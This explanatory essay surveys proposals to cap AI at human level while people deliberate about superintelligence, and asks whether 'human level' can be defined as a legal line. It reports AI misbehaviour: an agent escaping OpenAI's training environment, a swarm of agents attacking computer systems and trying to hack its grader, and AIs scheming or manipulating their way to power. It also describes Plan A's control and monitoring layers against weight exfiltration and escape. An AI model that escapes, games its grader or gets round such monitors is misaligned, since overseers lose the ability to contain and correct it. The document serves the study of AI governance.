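# Capping AI at human level during a period of reflection on superintelligence

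## What does it mean to cap AI at human level while people decide about superintelligence?

A cap on AI at human level is a proposed rule that would let developers build general AI systems about as capable as skilled people, but forbid anything stronger until humanity has decided what to do about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. People would use the human-level systems as advisors to help them decide whether they want superintelligence and, if so, on what terms. The cap is a middle path between two other proposals. One is to allow only narrow AI tools during the deliberation, and the other is to first build a superintelligence that shares human goals and then deliberate with its help.

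The matter is urgent in December 2026 because AI already exceeds people in some fields. In November an AI system wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859, as Landymore noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Leading developers also now discuss limits openly. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same day, Dario Amodei of the rival developer Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

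### The long reflection

The idea that humanity should stop and think before taking steps it cannot undo is older than the proposals for a cap. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill named it the "long reflection". In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord described it as the middle phase of a three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is very low. It then takes as long as it needs to work out the best use of its potential, and only after that acts on the answer. Ord compared this to putting out the fires in a house and fitting alarms and sprinklers before deciding what to do with one's resources.

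The reflection should settle which kind of future is best. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) allows for several ways in which this question might have no answer, in passages reproduced in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the subject. The aim is to find the moral truths if there are any, and otherwise to find what people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even ideal reflection would leave people divided, the aim is the future that best reconciles the remaining views; a note to the passage considers deals that would divide the galaxies between rival worldviews. The long reflection therefore does not presuppose that everyone will eventually agree, although readers often think it does.

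Estimates of how long the reflection would last vary enormously. Ord guessed centuries or more. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short time compared with the billions of years that might follow. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists figures that run into the millions of years. These are guesses, and MacAskill has since moved away from them. His 2026 essay for Forethought, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea he calls viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, even though nobody can yet describe that future. He adds in a footnote that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, with superintelligence doing much of the thinking.

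A cap would probably give people much less time than the philosophers had in mind. AI 2040, for instance, a plan discussed further in the next section, delays superintelligence by ten years. But people would also have less to decide. They would have to settle, or at least make progress on, whether and how to build superintelligence, rather than find the best future for the galaxy.

Irreversible choices should wait because a society can still make them later, but cannot undo them if it finds a better argument. MacAskill's usual example is settling other stars. According to the notes that 80,000 Hours published with another of his interviews, people of every past age held moral views that now look horrifying, people today are probably no different, and a humanity that expands too soon would carry its errors with it. Ord gives a political example, in which a small group lives well while oppressing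 everyone else, and might use surveillance, lie detection and genetic engineering to make the arrangement permanent. He distinguishes this from a civilisation that follows a bad path for millions of years but could still turn back. He considers that a failure to achieve humanity's potential, but reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for the point at which turning back becomes impossible. Superintelligence belongs among the choices that should wait if people may be unable to get rid of it once it exists.

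Some criticisms of the idea also apply to a cap. The EA Forum entry records an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that bringing existential risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about matters like global governance, which the reflection should be free to make. The objection applies strongly to a cap because a worldwide system able to stop anyone from building stronger AI is a major piece of global governance, and people would have to set it up before deliberating.

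A second objection is that a standstill would make people worse at thinking. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), a writer who posts as Larks argues that war and commerce punish societies and firms that misunderstand the world. Without those pressures, Larks argues, the ideas that spread will be those that are fun to believe or useful for stigmatising opponents, and politics will become a fight over fixed resources. Larks mostly objects to halting economic growth and space settlement, and concedes that MacAskill may not intend to halt growth. The objection has less force against a cap on AI, which leaves most of ordinary economic life running.

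A long reflection may also leave most people out. Ord likens it to the Renaissance, but *Reading List Preview* points out that most people alive at the time had no part in the Renaissance. Those who enjoy moral argument might reach agreement among themselves and conclude that anyone who disagrees has not reflected enough. Arden Koehler, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, asked Ord whether the reflection would just look like politics. He conceded much of the point. He said that present political discourse is very poor, and that the reflection would need to reach conclusions people could still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce based on who holds power today.

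That is a very high standard for unaided humans, which is one reason to want help from AI. Ord did not propose slowing AI down to reach it. In another interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he agreed that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom but advised against trying to slow technology, because other countries would move ahead of any that held back, and campaigners would mostly annoy the people they hoped to persuade. He thought it was better to work on wisdom. Supporters of a cap want to stop humanity's power from growing for a while and also use existing AI to increase its wisdom.

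### Human-level AI, tools and advisors

Human-level AI does most cognitive tasks about as well as capable people, but definitions differ considerably on which people and which tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, adopt a definition that requires a system to outperform at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* pauses later, at what can be called the top-expert level, where AI matches the best human experts at almost everything. A system that meets the first definition may still be far below the best specialists, so two people who favour a "human-level" cap may mean quite different systems.

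Tool AI does bounded tasks under human direction and has no broad autonomy. Examples include programs that only translate or only predict the shapes of proteins. An AI advisor is a general system that can answer questions on subjects as different as tax law and the ethics of digital minds. It gives people analysis, forecasts and arguments, and leaves the decisions to them.

Leaving the decisions to people makes AI safer, up to a point. Ord said in 2020 that he would worry much less about a very intelligent system that only answered questions, because it would not resemble a new species competing with humanity. But he added that if the system chooses each answer for its consequences, such as getting a high rating for accuracy, it is still an agent pursuing a goal, even though answering is its only kind of action. Most of the problems of agents then remain, which matters for any plan that relies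 on AI advisors. Ord would prefer a system that gives an answer because it is true, whatever the consequences.

AI systems can also move from advising to deciding because people let them, without anyone breaking a rule. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill places AI systems on a spectrum from a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, to a system with goals entirely its own. Advisors fall somewhere in between. He expects that people will hand over more and more of their decisions as they come to trust such systems, and that many will not mind which way the systems guide them.

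### Three orders of events

The disagreement over the middle path is largely about what should come first.

In the *tools first* approach, developers stop short of general human-level AI, and people deliberate with only narrow tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who do not themselves propose such a limit, recommend building AI tools for forming accurate beliefs, striking deals and making decisions, and many of these could be narrow. Narrow tools have little room to steer the deliberation, but people must do the hard thinking themselves, at human speed. Today's chatbots are also already general, and hundreds of millions of people consult them on personal matters, so a strict version of this approach would take away a service people already use.

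Under a *human level first* approach, developers are allowed to build general AI up to the cap, and people use it as an advisor before deciding about superintelligence.

Under the *superintelligence first* approach, developers build a superintelligence that is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend, and people then deliberate with its help. People get the best help and the shortest wait, and nobody has to enforce a cap. This approach is also closer than a cap to what MacAskill first described, since the billions of people debating in his scenario already had "vast intelligence compared to what we have now".

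MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if alignment succeeds, the aligned AI won't solve every other problem. They report that many who expect superintelligence believe roughly that either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds and the AI solves everything else. But some problems will arrive before superintelligence does, and some solutions are only available early. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but refuse once one of them knows.

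Their other argument is about speed. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They ask the reader to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 with the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Superintelligent advisors would help, but the important decisions would still depend on how fast humans think and institutions act. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this to argue for preparing early, not for capping AI. But it does show why "align it first and ask it later" might leave people very little time to ask.

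### The argument for the middle order

The case for putting human-level AI first rests on four premises.

1. People need more help than tools give. The questions are hard, they cut across many fields, and they come on top of everything else that governments and citizens have to deal with. If narrow tools would do nearly as well, there is no reason to accept the added risk of general systems. The later question that tests this premise is what human-level advisors would add that tools do not.

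2. People can still check advice from human-level AI. An advisor about as good as a human expert gives arguments that other experts can follow, and a second advisor can attack them. Courts and cabinets already handle human experts in this way. The analogy is imperfect, since an AI system can run as a great many copies and write faster than anyone reads. The later question is whether people would be able to check and resist such advice.

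3. Superhuman AI could steer the deliberation or end it. It might steer by persuading people in ways they cannot detect, and it might end the deliberation by taking control or by handing control to whoever owns it. Altman and Brockman go further in a passage that Faisal quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026): even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Nor is alignment at that level something to take for granted. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the AI companies' plans for alignment might work but sees no compelling evidence yet that they will survive the step from human-level to superhuman AI, according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview. Two later questions bear on this premise: the one about resisting advice,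 for the steering, and the one about whether a cap spreads power or concentrates it, for the danger that a few people end the deliberation on everyone's behalf.

4. A cap keeps the choice open. People who have held back can still build superintelligence later, and people who have built it may not be able to undo it. But a cap does this only while it holds. The later questions are therefore whether anyone can define "human level" precisely enough for a rule, what one could measure to keep a model below the line, and whether rival companies and states would comply. A cap that nobody could ever lift would close the choice from the other side, so the question of when it would end belongs here as well.

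The first premise rules out relying on tools alone, and the third rules out building superintelligence first. The second and fourth are meant to show that the remaining option is safe enough and worth the delay. The argument may be weakest where it combines the first two premises, because an advisor is most useful when it sees something people would have missed, and that is also when people find it hardest to tell whether it is right.

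Another difficulty is that systems below the cap could pose some of the dangers of superhuman AI described in the third premise, if a scenario Ord sketched in 2020 is right. In it, an AI without a robot body gains the power of a nation state by paying, threatening and enticing people over the internet. Ord stressed that humans already have every ability in the story. He noted that Stalin and Hitler each began as one person and gained their power by manipulating others.

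## Who proposes such a cap, and what would each version allow?

In the second half of 2026, several people in and around the AI industry proposed limits on how capable AI should become or how fast it should improve. The most detailed proposal is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published shorter proposals, and speakers at a conference in Berkeley raised the idea without giving details. Only the scenario would clearly hold AI near human level for years, and the group wants that time mainly for safety research.

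### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group is headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which an uncontrolled race to superintelligence ends in extinction or oligarchy. It presents the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the text, explains its assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario stipulates that the US government makes only good decisions, while all other governments behave as they realistically would, which includes trying to cheat. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview about the plan, report that its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

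In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029 that stops superintelligence from arriving in 2030. American leaders want to slow down but fear that China would overtake them. China is willing to sign because it has similar worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move almost all existing chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.

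They then speed up again. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. The companies can still sell what they build, and people everywhere can use it. Other countries follow the rules in return for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but they get little real say.

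In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the cap on AI capabilities when it reaches the level of top human experts. The pause lasts until about 2040, when people trust the AIs enough to let them make final decisions on matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after.

The authors would cap AI at top-expert level because they think people could still contain such systems if they turned out to be misaligned. Alexander thinks today's alignment methods, which work fairly well on current systems, may also work fairly well on top-expert systems. Alignment may get harder on the way to superintelligence, as AI systems act more independently, scheme more consistently and meet more situations unlike those in their training. Nobody knows at what capability level this becomes a serious problem, so the authors rely mainly on control, which means making sure AI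 systems cannot do great harm even if they try.

Control works in layers. The AIs run in guarded data centres whose outgoing connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, would take decades. Guards check people for storage devices as they enter or leave. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the systems do and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. The monitors can also follow the AIs' written reasoning, because the companies are no longer racing and have no reason to adopt faster methods that would make it unreadable. Under very tight conditions, researchers deliberately create misaligned systems to test their skill at hacking and at manipulating people, and make sure that it would not be enough for them to get out. If some AIs escape anyway, people are ready to bargain with them. Alexander accepts that none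 of this would hold a superintelligence.

On this reasoning, the right place to stop depends on how good the guards are, and human expert level is only a rough guide. If systems well below top-expert level could break out or talk their way out, the cap would have to be lower. Organisations have long experience of guarding secrets against clever people, but not against billions of them working together.

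The proposal would not set the cap much lower, because it relies on the AIs' labour. The AIs would first help make AI trustworthy enough to do honest safety research, since a misaligned system might only pretend to do it. They would then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they would replace present-day AI with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour researchers can prove.

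The capped AIs also do much of the economy's work. They soon become able to take most white-collar jobs. Rodriguez and Cox describe an AI population that doubles once or twice a year, with economic growth of about 85 percent by 2032–33. Governments pay each person a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices. Fast growth could start a new arms race, because a country that grew much faster than its rival could soon overpower it. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

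Life under this cap would change much faster than it does today. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even a lower cap that froze AI at its present level would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary.

### Why the authors fear going too slowly

A longer pause would give people more time for safety research and deliberation. The authors decided against one mainly because the deal would probably collapse. Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties START and New START, which lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted little more than two years. If the US and China fell out before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that geopolitical conditions might then be worse.

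Cheating is another reason to keep the pause short. Each government might be running a covert project that uses a small, hidden share of its chips to train AI beyond the agreed limit. By the paper's calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research themselves and progress accelerates sharply. The pause is meant to end before then. Ordinary technical progress also works against a long pause. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of doing so. Stopping that progress completely might take authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

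Alexander adds a consideration that the main text leaves out. While people wait, they remain exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Eventually the risk from waiting outweighs the risk from going ahead, which he thinks will happen in decades rather than centuries.

For these reasons, the authors expect to have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal. That is too short for a long reflection, which Ord guesses would take centuries. Anyone who wants a much longer deliberation would have to show that a treaty could last that long, or find a way to make its collapse less dangerous.

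The authors take seriously one such alternative, Plan S, which is a complete halt lasting for decades or longer. *Executive summary*, a digest of the scenario, reproduces a passage in which they recommend Plan S to readers who think that the deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early on would do little for safety. In the discussion under the announcement, one of them wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant preferred either a pause of more than 25 years or a variant of Plan A that restricts the supply of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. That participant estimated that heavy restrictions on compute could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves.

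How long the pause should last depends partly on who is supposed to make progress during it. A few years may be enough under Plan A, where AIs do most of the thinking, but making humans wiser first may take generations. Another commenter wanted to use the extra time to raise human intelligence with technology, then leave the question of superintelligence to those wiser people. The reply was that raising the whole world's intelligence that far would be almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely even within 60.

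### Deliberation in Plan A

The scenario includes AI advisors, which its authors hope will grow out of today's forecasting tools into a wide range that voters, politicians and journalists use to judge where policies would lead. In the story, trustworthy advisors create the political will for the rest of the plan by convincing people that the policies they recommend will go well and that the alternatives will go badly. But the authors have already chosen the good policies, so the scenario illustrates how advisors might win support for a plan more than how they would help people who do not know which plan to choose.

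During the pause, people also discuss which values aligned AIs should have. They might want the AIs to obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on their own. Alexander calls this discussion something between research and debate, and he does not expect it to end in worldwide agreement. He thinks each country will probably give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs will then settle conflicts by bargaining among themselves.

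In Alexander's account, most of what Ord and MacAskill meant by a long reflection happens after superintelligence is built. Superintelligences solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions, then work with human governments to determine the best future for humanity. Plan A therefore uses human-level AI for safety research but leaves the hardest moral questions until there is superintelligence to help. It also gives people no clear moment to decide whether they want superintelligence at all. Once people trust the AIs, Alexander would let the AIs judge how long it takes to be sure that superintelligence is safe, even if that takes until 2100.

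### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman propose two principles in OpenAI's essay of 30 November 2026. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

The first principle presupposes that somebody builds superintelligence, so the limit may be well above human level. Altman and Brockman also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, but they do not ask developers to wait until the public has decided whether to build it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the question they leave to society is how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

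Their first threshold might still come earlier, because they write that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If a system no smarter than a person learned to hide its reasoning, monitoring could fail, and developers would then have to stop below human level until they could fix the problem. The proposal is therefore less tied to any level of intelligence than its wording suggests.

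Faisal reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Because the limits are relative to human ability, the same gap between people and machines would allow stronger machines if new tools or better education helped people understand AI better. A fixed ceiling at the level of today's experts would not rise as people improved.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now, but it would be too harsh if governments or companies agreed on a first limit, because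 developers would then have to stop there until they had demonstrated safeguards.

The essay's best evidence for shared rules is OpenAI's experience. The company reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause weakened its position against competitors. A company that takes such precautions alone may fall behind. However, OpenAI paused because of an accident, and the decision had nothing to do with public deliberation.

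### Amodei's slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for slower AI progress but says he is not asking for a halt. He had two reasons for writing in September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

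He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices from inside the company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

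Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it for alignment. He did not favour a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Plan A also calls for researchers to work with capable systems before going further, but it would then stop there for years, while Amodei would keep moving. He also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give it more time to deliberate. However, he treats this as a further benefit of slowing down, and his three steps are about safety and verification.

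In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the usual kind of cap, calling it both infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside the companies. It would also pace progress generally and set "speed limits" on AI that improves AI.

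The speed limit is a waiting period. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each round of improvement needed a new model, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year and a 14-day wait up to 26. Neither wait would limit how much the AI improved in each round, so its capabilities could still pass human level quickly. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. That delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but it is very short for a period of reflection.

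Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that states should be free to add stricter rules to a federal law. But he objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essay, in which Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the industry towards safer practices. This encourages others to race as well, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the strategy does more harm than good. His objection would be weaker against a ceiling than it is against pacing, because a ceiling would eventually force the leading company to stop.

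### Talk of a limit at The Curve

In early October 2026, speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, came closer to proposing a ceiling. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several of them thought people may want to limit how intelligent future systems can become. A strict enough limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The audience included executives of leading AI companies, officials and people from nonprofit organisations. The sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speakers, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence these speakers have.

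The speakers gave few details, but Newton suggests some forms a limit could take. Governments could restrict the use of the strongest models for AI research. They could limit how much compute a system gets or how many copies of itself it may run. They could ban companies from releasing models above a certain level.

A restriction on AI research would mostly slow progress, as Amodei's waiting period would. A limit on copies would leave each system as clever as before but reduce what many of them could do together. A ban on release would keep superhuman systems from the public but let their developers continue using them, which could give a few companies advice that nobody else had. Newton adds that no single company or country could impose such limits, that the means to enforce them do not exist yet, and that the current US government opposes them.

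### How the versions compare

Under the version in the last row of the table, AI systems advise people, who make the decisions. This version best fits the case for a human-level reflection period.

| Proposal | Level capped | Role allowed to AI | Who gets access | Duration | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A rising ceiling, then a pause at top-expert level | Most white-collar work, safety research and advice | Everyone in the world, through monitored data centres | Deal in 2029, pause from the mid-2030s to about 2040 | Time to solve alignment |
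| OpenAI | Not set; possibly above human level | No restriction to advice | Customers of competing companies | Open-ended; limits loosen over time | Keeping people in control |
| Amodei | No ceiling; a slower rate of progress | Commercial use continues; a wait before AI improves AI | Customers of competing companies | A year or two of extra time would help | Time for safety work to catch up |
| Speakers at The Curve | Possibly no superhuman AI | Not worked out | Not worked out | Not worked out | Avoiding loss of control |
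| Advisors only | About human level | Analysis, forecasts and arguments | Not worked out | Until people decide about superintelligence | Deliberation |

Plan A comes closest to the advisors-only version in the level of capability it allows, but it gives AI a much larger role than advising. Its AIs would do most office work, run laboratories and multiply every year. The two companies' proposals differ even more from the advisors-only version, because both would let developers continue towards superintelligence if safety kept up.

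The companies' leaders say that people should stay in charge, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that they have no developed plan for it. Most of them reject handing control to AI, he writes, but they talk vaguely about democratic processes and hope that people will work something out with wiser AIs. The only less bad alternative he knows of is to refrain from building superintelligence. A reflection period could supply part of the missing plan, but its supporters would have to specify who deliberates, how they reach a decision and what developers must do afterwards.

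No one has worked out the advisors-only version in nearly as much detail as Plan A. A cap on capability would not by itself keep AI in an advisory role, because a system able to advise a finance minister can also write software, run a company or do AI research. An advisors-only rule would also have to limit what people may use the systems for, and it would probably have to bar AI research in particular. Otherwise the systems could help build their successors during the period of reflection.

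This version would also give up much of what makes Plan A attractive to governments and voters. Alexander's case for Plan A rests on a surplus so large that everyone can gain from it, including people who want rapid growth. A country that used human-level AI only for advice would forgo most of that surplus and have a strong motive to break the rule. But it would also have fewer powerful systems at work in its economy and less new technology to monitor. Supporters could allow some economic uses as a compromise, but each one would make people more dependent on the systems whose future they were supposed to be deciding.

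## Can "human level" be defined precisely enough for a rule?

An advisors-only rule would hold AI at about human level, but a law would need a more exact limit. Two inspectors who examined the same model should reach the same verdict, and the rule should catch the systems people are worried about. No leading definition of human-level AI meets both requirements. A cap needs an upper limit, but most of these definitions were meant to identify when AI reaches a milestone, and a system can be far past the milestone and still fit the definition.

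### What the phrase leaves open

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that there is no single human level because people's abilities differ so much. Definitions therefore vary. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the field's usual name for human-level AI, to mean a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot draft a tax treaty, so an AI advisor capped at that level in every field would be of little use to a government.

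Plan A would cap AI at the level of the best experts in every profession, and no single person is that good at all of them. Aguirre describes such a system as having the intelligence of a large collection of top experts. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. "Human level" therefore covers everything from systems weaker than today's chatbots to something close to superintelligence.

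The human standard also rises as people get better tools and textbooks. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They avoid this problem by comparing AI with people who have only the technology of 2010. A law would need a similar fixed date, or the cap would rise every time AI made people more productive.

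The choice of tasks is just as open. Definitions variously refer to "most" tasks, "a wide range", "virtually all" or "all", and the wording greatly affects which systems a rule would cover. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. That is a reasonable description, but as a legal test it would exempt a system that surpassed humans at every cognitive task except one.

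Whether an AI is far above human level or roughly at it can also depend on how often it has to succeed. Researchers often measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a person would need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 percent time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 percent time horizon of only hours or days. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Aguirre notes that a job with 20 steps succeeds about half the time if each step goes right 97 percent of the time.

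Even close colleagues can interpret the same definition very differently. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. One of the project's authors explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80 percent time horizon this requires is one year, while the author's own is 125 years. They disagree about how reliable the AI has to be and how to count the time for a task that many people do in parallel. If colleagues can differ this much, a company and its regulator could surely disagree too.

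Cost also complicates the comparison. Aguirre estimates that o3, a model OpenAI announced in 2024, used 10²¹ to 10²² computing operations on each of a set of puzzles that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Solving them as fast as people do would require at least ten thousand times the computing speed he thinks a model needs to keep pace with a person reading and writing. Such a system matches people in accuracy but not in cost. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. If a rule set a budget for the test, the same model would fall below the line one year and above it a few years later.

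Finally, "a system" may mean one running copy of a model or all of them together. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. An inspector who tested one agent for an afternoon would learn little about what all of them could do together.

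### Four definitions tested as legal lines

The best-known attempt to put human level on a scale is *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. It ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper compares systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English. MacAskill and Moorhouse took their 90 percent threshold from this scale.

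The scale specifies which people to compare AI with and offers an obvious place for a cap, just below "superhuman". But it doesn't specify the tasks, and a general system's level depends on its performance on most of them. A system could be superhuman at a third of all tasks and still be rated "competent". Percentiles also stop being informative at the top, because a system slightly better than the best human gets the same score as one vastly better. In 2023 this hardly mattered, because the paper that introduced the scale placed ChatGPT at "emerging", the lowest level of AI on it.

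Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are much more specific about the tasks. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it by adapting the tests psychologists use on people. Ten abilities count for 10 percent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

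This is the most exact of the definitions, but it would make a bad cap. Its mathematics test ends at calculus, so a model that proves century-old conjectures gets the same 10 percent as GPT-5. The other abilities have ceilings too, so once a model has full marks for speed, reading a thousand times faster than a person doesn't raise its score. Because the score is a total, a weakness in one ability can also hide strength in the rest. If a law forbade any model from scoring 100 percent, a developer could leave out long-term memory, which would limit the model to 90 percent, and make it as superhuman as the developer liked in everything else.

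Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to show how far AI still had to go, so none of this is a fault in their paper. They were measuring the breadth of human-like ability, and they say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Their framework is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam, and people can supplement it with the best tests available at the time. That keeps it up to date, but a rule based on it would leave a lot of room for legal disputes.

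Aguirre thinks a single scale of intelligence misses what makes AI dangerous. He looks at three properties: autonomy, or how independently a system acts; generality, or how many kinds of task it can do; and intelligence, or how well it does them. He wrote in 2025 that only humans currently combine high levels of all three, and he wants to keep AI from doing so. He would allow a highly intelligent protein-folding program because it is narrow, and an intelligent general assistant if people direct what it does.

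This suits advisors well, which need generality and intelligence but not much autonomy, because people make the decisions. But autonomy is easy to add. Aguirre observes that developers can turn a language model into an agent with a wrapper, a program that feeds the model its next instruction and carries out its answers. He estimated a 90 percent chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining current systems with known techniques. Someone could turn a permitted advisor into a prohibited agent in an afternoon without changing the model, so the rule would have to cover how people run a model as well as how they train it. Aguirre uses the triple combination to decide which developers should be strictly liable for harm, but his hard caps apply to computation.

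Plan A's top-expert level is the one that has been proposed as a stopping point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader replied that this definition is useless without specifying "virtually", and compared it to predicting when a spaceship will reach "almost" the speed of light, since 99 percent of that speed is much harder to reach than 98 percent.

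A more basic difficulty with using the definition as a cap is that "at least as good" sets only a minimum, which a superintelligence would also meet. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described the capped systems as "exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession". That wording sets a maximum too, but nobody knows how to train a system that exactly matches the best surgeon, the best lawyer and the best physicist at the same time. Developers would reach one of those levels first and overshoot it before reaching the others.

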